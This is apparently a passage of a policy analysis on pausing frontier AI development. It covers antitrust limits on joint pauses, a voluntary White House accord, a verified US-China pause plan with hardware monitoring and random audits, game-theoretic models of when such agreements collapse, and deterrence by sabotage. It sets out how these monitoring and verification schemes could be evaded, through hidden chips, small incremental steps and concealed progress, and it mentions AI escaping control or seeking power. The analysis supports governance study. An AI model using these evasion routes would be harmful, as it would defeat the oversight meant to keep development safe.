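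The prospect of a lawsuit could be enough to prevent a pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, legal costs that took 14% of the value of pacing would make both firms prefer to race. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law may also deter more modest cooperation, such as joint safety testing.

Firms might face less legal risk if each published its own progress and slowed down because it saw the others slowing, without promising anything. Pacing works roughly this way in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a court could still infer an agreement from what the firms said and did.

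Governments could remove much of the difficulty. Federal enforcers, who had an inquiry open in 2026 on agreements between competitors, could issue guidance on when they would judge a joint pause by the rule of reason. Congress could also require developers to stop at specified levels of capability. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution because obeying such a law would not be a conspiracy, but in June he saw no sign of one coming. He does not want a general exemption for AI companies, which they could use as cover for ordinary collusion.

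### The White House accord

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). On September 29, he nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of six AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

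Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out four layers of oversight that the companies are to have:

- Technical controls. Companies monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment, and make sure that the models do not break into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same things.
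- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from both.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI.

The accord could still make a later agreement easier, because outside auditors are a first step towards letting companies check on each other. But it does not set up a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits without either learning how fast the other was moving. It is also not a law, so it does not give them the legal mandate that would settle the antitrust problem.

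In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would go further. It would require companies to assess risks, accept testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to control the pace of frontier development more generally. He described the steps Anthropic had already taken towards this as voluntary and unilateral. As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have agreed on any joint limit on the speed of development. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made its training delay conditional on a rival doing the same.

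## A verified pause between the United States and China

American companies that slow down together gain only as much time as foreign developers need to catch up. For a longer slowdown, the United States would need China to slow down too, and each government would want proof that the other was doing so. The AI Futures Project published the most detailed proposal for such an agreement, Plan A, in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the plan's advice as "slow everything down".

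In November, Gan (2026) estimated in *Agreements Have a Clock* that any agreement of this kind could last about 19 months under his main assumptions. The pause in Plan A lasts five years.

### What Plan A proposes

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. It tells a year-by-year story in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave as they realistically would, which includes working against America when they have reason to. The plan therefore assumes that the United States would want a deal and tries to show that China would accept one.

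| Period | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models in monitored data centers, under a limit on capability that both countries raise at the same rate |
| 2035 to 2040 | Both countries pause at about the level of the best human experts, and huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment |
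| 2040 | Development restarts and leads to superintelligence |

Plan A is about six years of pacing followed by a five-year pause. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that the group were "not exactly de-growthers". They chose to pause at a level of AI capability where people could get a great deal of useful work out of the AIs and still confine them to guarded data centers, because confinement would not work with a superintelligence.

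The agreement depends on controlling AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and a few factories make them, so the two governments would tell these firms to supply only licensed customers, and both would send inspectors. The governments would then look for existing chips. Most are in data centers too big to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates the two countries could find 98.5% of them. Each country would put all these chips in data centers that the other could audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, developers would also have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove that they were running the code they claimed.

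Each side would also be able to undo the other's gains if the deal collapsed. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarizes an interview with Kokotajlo, describes two ways to do this. Each country could hold switches that disable the data centers the other had built since the deal. Or each could build its new data centers in a third country, with the United States building in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that the other could destroy them without starting a world war.

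Alexander thinks China might agree because its leaders share some American worries about the speed of AI, and because China is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. A tie would appeal less to a government that expected to catch up soon. American agreement is no more certain. A commenter on the announcement of Plan A objected that the plan assumes politicians will have adopted the AI safety community's worldview by 2028. The commenter thought a government might simply take over AI companies if voters disliked them enough.

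The AI Futures Project also wants the pause to end, because a deal that lasts too long may fail. Relations could worsen, as they did over the war in Ukraine, which led Russia to suspend the New START nuclear treaty in 2023. A secret project using hidden chips might slowly succeed. Chips and algorithms will also keep improving until ordinary university computers can train a dangerous model, and inspectors could not then find everyone able to train one.

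### How one country could check on the other

Inspectors would concentrate on chips because training a frontier model requires enormous computing power, and the buildings that hold the chips are much harder to hide than algorithms or data. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the computing power used in training has roughly doubled every six months for the past decade.

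A government can use satellite images to track its rival's data center construction without the rival's help. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends this as one check among several. The government's spies may also find sites that the rival did not declare. But neither method reliably shows what the chips inside a building are computing, so the government needs the rival's cooperation to learn that.

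Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe how it could do so without handing over its secrets. The method would work roughly like this:

1. Inspectors from both countries examine a data center and fit recording devices to its network, then keep the equipment under constant watch.
2. The devices turn the data that passes through them into short strings called cryptographic commitments. These work like fingerprints. They reveal nothing about the data, but if anybody changes the data later, the fingerprint no longer matches.
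3. The inspecting country receives the fingerprints, and the operator of the data center keeps the data.
4. The inspectors later pick some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to load the matching data into a neutral data center that both countries built and guard together.
5. Software there confirms that the data matches the fingerprints and tests whether the work followed the rules. Both countries learn the result, and the inspectors never see the data.

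Inspectors don't have to examine everything if they choose what to check at random, as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* also proposes. Suppose 1% of a data center's records show forbidden work. Inspectors who check 100 records at random have a 63% chance of finding at least one violation, and checking 300 raises the chance to 95%.

Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce the fingerprints themselves. Designing new features and getting them into most of the world's chips would take years. Nobody can inspect the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a country could never be sure that its rival's chips had no hidden functions. Devices outside the chip are simpler, and the two countries could make them together in older factories. Harack and colleagues think several months of concentrated work might be enough to build and install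 them.

Monitoring equipment would be cheap compared with the data centers it monitors. Cankaya, in *Research Note*, estimates that devices on a data center's external connections would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data center itself. Much more data moves between the chips inside, so recording it is harder and would have to be introduced gradually. The AI Futures Project expects all the monitoring hardware together to add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data center.

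### Where the checks are weakest

Most of this equipment does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues judged how well countries could verify several kinds of agreement in 2025 and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
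| Regulate weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

A pause depends on regulating computing in data centers, which could not yet be verified when these sources were written. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, thinks verification research needs significant progress before governments could be confident in the results. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that Plan A's own assessment rates core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. The AI Futures Project expects the technology to take one to two years. An agreement in 2029 therefore remains possible if governments or donors pay for the work well before they know whether they will need it. Assuming that the checks will be ready partly means assuming that governments or donors will act in time.

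Inspectors can sample only the records of data centers they know about. The AI Futures Project assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5% of its chips and uses them for the most dangerous military AI it can build. It calculates that this secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. But *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain. The most powerful consumer graphics cards could also help such a project, since they are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips.

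Inspection can also endanger the country that allows it. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because whatever a country reveals to prove that it is complying may also help its rival attack it. An inspector who confirms that a military data center is not training a forbidden model might also learn what the military uses it for. Limiting what the inspector sees reduces this risk but makes it harder to verify that the country is complying.

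The neutral data center is meant to avoid this choice by letting each side learn only whether the other has obeyed. Harack and colleagues expect it to reduce the conflict but not remove it, and they advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment. Friedman doubts that any such system can work without trust. Each country, he argues, would still have to trust the original declarations, the monitoring hardware and the people who settle disputes, and trust its rival not to use inspections for spying. He adds that even perfect checks give neither state a reason to stay in the agreement once the balance of power has changed.

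### If only the leader stops

Gan first models what happens without an agreement, when a leading country halts and a follower six months behind keeps going. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less as the gap shrinks, and the follower has to make the last of the progress mostly through its own research. It takes 12 months to close the six-month gap.

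The 12 months are an assumption, which Gan took from the AI Futures Project along with the six-month lead. He then worked out how much diffusion there must be for both figures to hold. Let u be the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts. If research speed is constant, the catch-up time divided by the original lead is

(1+u) ln(1+u) / u.

For this to equal 2, u must be about 3.9, so diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at the start. In Gan's full model, where research accelerates, the share is 81%. In the simpler version, with the same 12 months, the share would be 94% if the assumed lead were four months and 58% if it were eight. Nobody has measured the true share for China.

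If the share is anywhere near 80%, the PauseAI US director's claim that American restraint alone would slow everyone, because competitors would have no frontier research to imitate, has some merit. In the constant-speed version, the follower still catches up, but by then it has slowed to about a fifth of its original speed. After that, the claim depends on how fast the follower can progress with no one to copy. In Gan's model, it continues at about 13% of the leader's normal pace. If the leader paused for three years, the follower would be ahead for roughly the last two. The leader would then restart with all the computing power it had accumulated and still be the first to reach AI that outperforms top human experts, in month 39.6. In that case, a long unilateral pause would be disastrous only if the follower could use its temporary lead to do lasting harm.

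The model also fixes the follower's behavior in advance. A real government might spend more on its own research once diffusion stopped, or reduce its efforts because nobody was ahead of it. Gan's 81% describes only how knowledge spreads, so it can't be used to predict how a government would respond.

A rule that makes the leader's AI safer can make the world less safe if the follower is racing. The table gives the chance of a global catastrophe in Gan's scenario. In the middle column, the danger ends everywhere once one country has AI that outperforms top experts, perhaps because that country uses it to defend everyone. In the last column, each country's AI remains dangerous until that country has such AI itself.

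| What the countries do | First arrival ends the danger | Each country has to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader halts for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 94% |
| The leader puts 5% of its computing power into stronger models and 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |
| The leader caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| The leader does AI research only with older models | 87% | 97% |
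| Both halt for 24 months and work on safety | 7% | 79% |

The monthly cap lowers the risk from the leader's own systems from 75% to 65%, and using older models lowers it to 68%. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research is a rule of the second type, though Gan models delays of months. But both the cap and the delay slow the leader mostly near the end, when its systems are most powerful. This gives the follower time to catch up, and global risk rises because two countries then run very dangerous systems side by side. The increase appears only if the first arrival ends the danger for everyone. Otherwise the risk is between 97% and 99% with or without these rules, and even a two-year pause by both countries achieves much less.

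### Why the agreement weakens with time

If two countries pause together, neither falls behind the other, so they can wait longer than a leader that pauses alone. Gan uses invented payoffs to examine whether both would keep such an agreement. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly resumes development gets 3.2 if it succeeds, and the country still pausing gets 0.6. Without inspections, these payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma.

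Inspections reduce the incentive to cheat. If a country discovers its rival's secret program in time, it resumes development too, and the cheater gets only 1. If the probability of timely discovery is q, a cheater's expected payoff is 3.2 − 2.2q, which falls below the 2.5 from keeping the pause once q exceeds about 32%. Inspectors therefore don't have to be nearly certain of catching a cheater to deter cheating.

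Inspectors have to find a secret program before it overtakes the leader, and they have less time to do so as the pause goes on. Both countries stop building stronger models, but in Gan's scenario their computing power keeps doubling every six months. This is the overhang that critics of the 2023 letter feared, although here it causes trouble before the pause ends. A secret program that starts later has more chips and catches up faster, even if the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed. Inspectors have to work faster to keep the same 32% chance of finding it in time, and that costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, the amount it gains when both pause instead of racing.

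| Months into the pause | Months a secret program needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when a secret program needs 6.9 months to catch up. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for them.

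An agreement can slow this process. If the follower also promises to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it, the pause makes both countries safer. Each then has more to lose by cheating and is willing to pay more for monitoring, so the agreement holds until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds at least until month 31.8. Gan's example stops there because he assumes a three-year pause, and a secret program would no longer have time to catch up before the pause was scheduled to end. If his equations are extended to a five-year pause like the one in Plan A, cooperation ends at about month 37. If monitoring instead costs twice the original amount, enough monitoring would cost each country 1.72 even on the first day, so the countries never reach an agreement.

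A 32% chance of discovery deters a country in this example, but it may not reassure the country's rival. A secret program would still have a 68% chance of succeeding if one were started, perhaps by a new leader who valued victory more than the last one did. Raising the chance of discovery to 90% would cost each country about 5.2 at the start, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. As in the other models, both countries racing remains an equilibrium even when a lasting agreement is possible.

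### What the dates depend on

Gan chose most of these numbers himself. He says the values he gives to survival and to strategic control are not based on evidence, and he calls the dates conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. He also discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and that he checked its output.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The agreement in the main example holds until month 18.9.

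| Assumption in the main example | Kind of premise | Change | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power doubles every six months | Technology and response, since companies decide how much to build | It doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| A country resumes development as soon as it discovers cheating | Response | It needs two months | Month 10.9 |
| Each country does its own safety research | Response | The follower matches the leader | Month 25.5 |
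| Each country expects half of the control if both race | Response | The leader expects 55% | Month 10.8 |
| The follower has far less computing power than the leader | Technology and response | It has as much, but is still six months behind | Never |

A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for the inspectors in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, even these two countries could start an agreement. A narrow gap is still a problem for Plan A, which would make research transparent. Transparency helps each country check on the other, but it also spreads the leader's methods, and as the gap narrows, each country has less time to respond to cheating.

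The dates also depend on the assumed danger, even if the assumptions about behavior stay the same. The governments in the main example see a 40% chance of catastrophe if both race. If they believed the 80% from Gan's wider scenario, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. After about six months of safety research, the danger would fall enough to make the threat to race believable, and the agreement could hold from then until month 10.4. But if the risk of developing at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, both countries would gain so little by pausing that the agreement would last only a few days. Greater danger gives both countries more reason to want a pause, but it can also leave them unable to enforce one, at least if their only response to cheating is to race.

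Plan A instead calls for disabling the computing power that the cheater has added since the deal. If that worked, growth in computing power would not shorten the time available, and the shrinking that Gan describes would nearly stop. But each country would have to believe that its switches still worked and that its rival would not use the rival's switches as a weapon.

The hidden chips would remain, but Gan's equations support the AI Futures Project's view that they would become dangerous only slowly. At full speed, the leading country in his model takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. A secret project with 1.5% of that country's original chips, all used for research, would need about 15 years to make the same progress if it got no more chips. If it could double its stock every six months, it would need only three and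 a half years. In that case, finding half of its chips at the start would delay it by less than six months, so inspectors would do better to watch the factories than to search for the last hidden chips. These figures leave out better algorithms, which would help the secret project and which it could copy if research were transparent.

### Earlier treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear weapons even though each expected the other to cheat. According to Gan, an official American assessment of verification under the START treaty in 1989 separated collecting information from judging whether a violation would matter and whether there would be time to respond. His model applies the same questions to AI. Harack and colleagues write that new methods for verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible, so better technology can lead to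 agreements that governments had thought out of reach.

These treaties had an advantage that a pause in AI would lack. A country that secretly built a few extra missiles gained little, because the other side already had thousands and could still retaliate. If a small lead in AI were decisive, a single successful violation would decide the outcome. Arms agreements also vary in how long they last. START and its successor together lasted a few decades, until 2026, which would be long enough for Plan A. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, by Alexander's count, which would be too short.

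The Montreal Protocol, under which nearly every country phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent for participation. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties succeed when their terms give each country reason to join and comply without being forced. Plan A tries to create such incentives by offering other countries access to the AIs, data centers on their territory and a share of the wealth. But a country that kept making the ozone-destroying chemicals could not use them to dominate its neighbors. The treaty is therefore good evidence that nearly all countries can give up something profitable, but weaker evidence that two rivals would give up something they believe could decide a war.

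Gan notes that rivals cooperate more easily when they share large stakes and there are few of them. This might make an AI agreement easier to reach, since a pause would at first need only two countries.

### What the two governments have done so far

By the autumn of 2026, neither government had shown much sign of wanting such a deal. Someone who believes, as Trump does, that whoever wins in AI wins altogether sees a lot to gain from breaking an agreement and little reason to expect China to keep one. Beijing was hostile to Amodei's essay, but Amodei also wanted to restrict China's access to chips, so that reaction does not show how China would respond to an offer to restrain both sides equally, as Plan A would.

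On September 25, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The dialogue does not limit what either may build, but each government could use it to learn how dangerous the other thinks AI is. That could be enough to produce a pause if the countries are in a coordination game, though not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Preparing for an agreement takes less political will than signing one. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments could begin by keeping better track of AI chips and the machines that make them, and by letting researchers from different countries work together on verification. A government could do most of this without slowing its own companies or deciding whether it would ever agree to a pause.

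## Restraint enforced by the threat of sabotage

Each country in Plan A could disable data centers that its rival had agreed to leave exposed. A state could also threaten to wreck its rival's AI projects without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that major powers will make such threats, and that this could hold all of them back. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

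### How the threat would work

The argument starts from rivals' fear of a state with sole control of superintelligence. That state might build weapons that nobody could resist, and no rival could rely on its promise not to use them. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore rather wreck the project than let the state finish it. They could begin with covert sabotage, escalate to overt cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centers or attack targets unrelated to AI. A state that expected this would see little point in seeking dominance.

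The threat does not cover all AI development. Hendrycks's example of a line that states should not cross is having thousands of AIs do AI research without people (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). States could still improve their models in other ways, so the result would be closer to pacing than to a pause.

For the threat to hold a state back, its rivals must be able to:

- see the project
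- recognize when it crosses the line
- stop it in time
- bring themselves to attack
- make the state believe all this beforehand

None of these conditions requires anyone to want a pause or keep a promise, which is a great advantage in a prisoner's dilemma. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations.

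The two-developer example shows how likely sabotage must be to succeed for the threat to deter a state from bidding for dominance. A state gets 50 points if it and its rival both hold back. A successful bid is worth 95 points if the state puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, or 60 if it puts the risk at 40%. If the rival stops the bid, the state gets 50 points minus whatever it lost by trying.

| Loss from a failed bid | Chance of being stopped that deters a bid (5% risk) | The same at a 40% risk |
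|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 90% | 67% |
| 10 points | 82% | 50% |
| 30 points | 60% | 25% |

Above a 50% risk, the state would not want to race alone, and no threat is necessary.

In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state loses about as much by halting its program as by having a rival wreck it, so it might as well try. In the table, this means the loss is small, so the threat deters only if sabotage is almost certain to succeed. Rivals could raise the loss by threatening other targets too. MIRI notes that this would turn deterrence by denial, which makes the bid fail, into deterrence by punishment, which makes the bidder suffer and is more likely to lead to war.

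Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. The state would have to spend money protecting its data centers instead of on research, and it might choose less risky methods. If it refused all talks and inspections, its rivals would at least know what it intended.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence discourages countries from launching a nuclear attack because they expect a devastating one in return. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list the features that make this deterrence effective and find most of them missing or doubtful for AI.

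| Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable trigger | No particular advance in AI clearly calls for an attack |
| A country can see missiles coming | Developers may hide a project, or outsiders may misjudge it |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could disguise the attacker |
| Enough weapons survive to strike back, and they almost certainly work | A state may lose the means to respond, and sabotage may fail |
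| Weapons do nothing until someone launches them | AI may escape human control |
| Both sides understand the threat | Governments do not yet accept these rules |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these are the wrong standards, because sabotage happens before the rival has its weapon. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The saboteur doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike, and the victim doesn't need to know who attacked, since a state can fear losing its project without knowing who would sabotage it.

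This reply deals well with revenge and attribution, but it doesn't address the problems of detecting the project, recognizing the line and making sabotage work. It also conflicts with Hendrycks and Khoja's claim, elsewhere in the defense, that early, limited attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line. A rival that mistakes sabotage for a software fault, or blames the wrong country, won't learn this from the attack.

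### Seeing the project and recognizing the line

Machines could gradually take over AI research from people. Anthropic already uses its models to help build their successors, and no single step needs to look like a bid for dominance. A state could exploit this by advancing in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't think the line past which AI research would provoke sabotage has to be exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threat. But a victim would notice such an attack at once. A vague line around AI research leaves each government to guess both what the other would tolerate and what its own spies have seen.

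Spies who watch chips and data centers may also misjudge a rival's progress. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, warns that these are unreliable signs because a breakthrough may come from a new algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost much less than its American competitors. Work spread across many laboratories would be even harder to track.

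False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one large project in 20 is a bid for dominance, and that spies flag 90% of the real bids and 10% of the other projects. Only about a third of the flagged projects would be real bids, so a government that attacked every one would mostly hit ordinary projects. If it waited for stronger evidence, it would miss more of the real bids.

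Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his coauthors hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to attack when a line is crossed unless it can detect the crossing, and it needs inspections to do that. Spying could solve this if it revealed enough to support a first threat. Otherwise, the government would have to threaten targets it can see, such as ordinary AI projects or things unrelated to AI.

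### Stopping it in time

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier development needs billions of dollars of hardware in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. They also say that in most projections, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence. If it took only days or weeks, as MIRI thinks possible, a rival might have no time to act.

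Sabotage might only cause delay. Developers can restore a corrupted model from a saved copy, and they can rebuild data centers. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI also describes war games in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but in the games MIRI's author had seen, spying, cyberattacks and missile strikes did not stop development.

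Sabotage that only delays a bid partly succeeds for someone who wants a slowdown, though not for someone who wants to deter the bid altogether. But governments busy repairing and defending their projects may not use the extra time to make AI safer.

### Whether anyone would dare

A threat is believable only if carrying it out would be better for the country making it than doing nothing. Suppose the United States tries for dominance at a 5% risk of catastrophe. If China does nothing, it expects 38 points, from a 95% chance of coming second to a safe system, worth 40, and a 5% chance of catastrophe, worth 0. If China attacks successfully, both countries return to 50 points, but the attack may start a war worth −100. China should attack only if the chance of war is below 8%. If coming second is worth 0 instead of 40, that limit rises to 33%.

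The threat is therefore much more believable from a government that expects total defeat. China might not expect that. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that it was only about six months behind, and it could try to steal the leading model instead of destroying it. Its nuclear arsenal might also still protect it from a country with superintelligence.

The United States could also try to deter the sabotage. In 2018 it declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja cite threats of this kind as evidence that vague red lines work. But if such threats work, they should also make China hesitate to launch a cyberattack on American data centers.

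Governments today regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data center as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change once officials grasp the danger, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They could be right about the long run, but the threat of sabotage has to be believable before anyone begins the AI development it is meant to deter.

Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares the AI race to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The comparison also fits sabotage, because each government wants the other to back down and so gains by appearing unable to back down itself. If both succeed in appearing that way, they collide.

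*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* claims that such threats cannot settle into an equilibrium, but in the example they can if sabotage is likely enough to work and unlikely enough to start a war. China would then carry out its threat, so the United States does better by holding back. But both governments have to judge these chances correctly, which makes the post's warning about miscalculation harder to answer than its claim about equilibrium.

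### Reasons to strike early or hide

A government that fears it will soon be unable to stop its rival has a reason to attack now. The rival knows this, so it may attack first to protect its own project. Arnold describes how this suspicion could build even if neither side had planned to seek dominance. Each side also has a reason to hide its progress and spread false information about it, which makes the other's suspicions harder to settle.

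Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race causes these dangers, with or without MAIM. Russia, for example, has a weak AI industry and might prefer war to waiting for someone else's superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to reduce the danger by discussing where the lines are, escalating in small steps, allowing inspections and not fortifying their data centers in threatening ways. *Against racing to AGI* also argues that a race makes escalation more likely. However, most of the recommended measures work only if rivals take part, so the more stable version of MAIM needs some of the cooperation that the basic threat was supposed to replace.

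### Five conditions at 80%

If the five conditions for deterrence are independent and each has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is about 33% (0.8⁵).

The five conditions are probably not independent. Good intelligence helps a government see a project, recognize the line and choose its targets, and being able to do all this makes its threats more credible. Shared causes like these raise the chance that all five conditions hold. If the first has an 80% chance and each of the others has a 90% chance once those before it hold, the chance of all five is 52%. If the five always held or failed together, it would be 80%.

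Some conditions can also work against each other. A state that believes the threat has more reason to hide its project. If its rivals' chance of seeing it fell to 50% as a result, and the other conditions stayed at 80%, the combined probability would be 20%. Fast progress might also frighten a government into attacking but leave it too little time. Inspections would make hiding harder, so dependence between the conditions probably raises the combined probability if states accept inspections and may lower it if they rely on spies.

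Deterrence could also succeed when some of the conditions are not met, because a state will hold back if it believes a bluff, but only until somebody tests the bluff.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025) contains a similar calculation. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it will then delay American development by at least six months through attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. The product is about 25%. Delaney treats the three premises as largely independent, but the multiplication doesn't require independence, because each estimate already assumes that the earlier premises hold. His figures are personal judgments. His scenario also counts a slowdown that follows actual attacks, so the chance that threats alone would be enough is lower.

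### What to do if the threat fails

MAIM rests on assumptions about what rivals can observe and whether their threats are believable, rather than on the assumption that they will cooperate. A state that expects effective sabotage holds back, but a state with the same technology and fear of domination may race if it doesn't expect such sabotage.

If the main problem is that violations are hard to observe, governments could set limits at an earlier stage of AI development. MIRI suggests restricting the manufacture of advanced chips or the amount of computing power in one place. Rivals could see and stop violations of these limits more easily, but the limits would also mean losing some of the benefits of AI. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, also from MIRI, combines such limits with a right to attack violators.

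If states would not dare to attack, or if their rivals would not believe their threats, an agreement has to give each side other reasons to comply. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) aims to deter conflict by making the AI industry and the systems around it more resilient, without disrupting American progress. Resilience might make war less likely, but it would not slow AI development.

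A government cannot fully protect its AI projects from sabotage while also leaving them open to it as a form of deterrence. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM should build data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, while those who prefer an American race should fortify data centers and threaten severe retaliation. Following Anthropic's recommendation that the industry protect future models from theft by foreign governments could therefore make theft harder during a race but also make sabotage less of a deterrent.

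Even successful deterrence may weaken as chips and algorithms improve. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a long standoff could make AI itself more dangerous, since each state would want systems that strongly favored its own side and policed its rivals. Such systems might be more inclined to seek power. Delaney recommends research on verification and alignment whichever policy a government prefers. Better verification would help a government enforce either a treaty or a threat, and progress on alignment would shorten the time either had to last.
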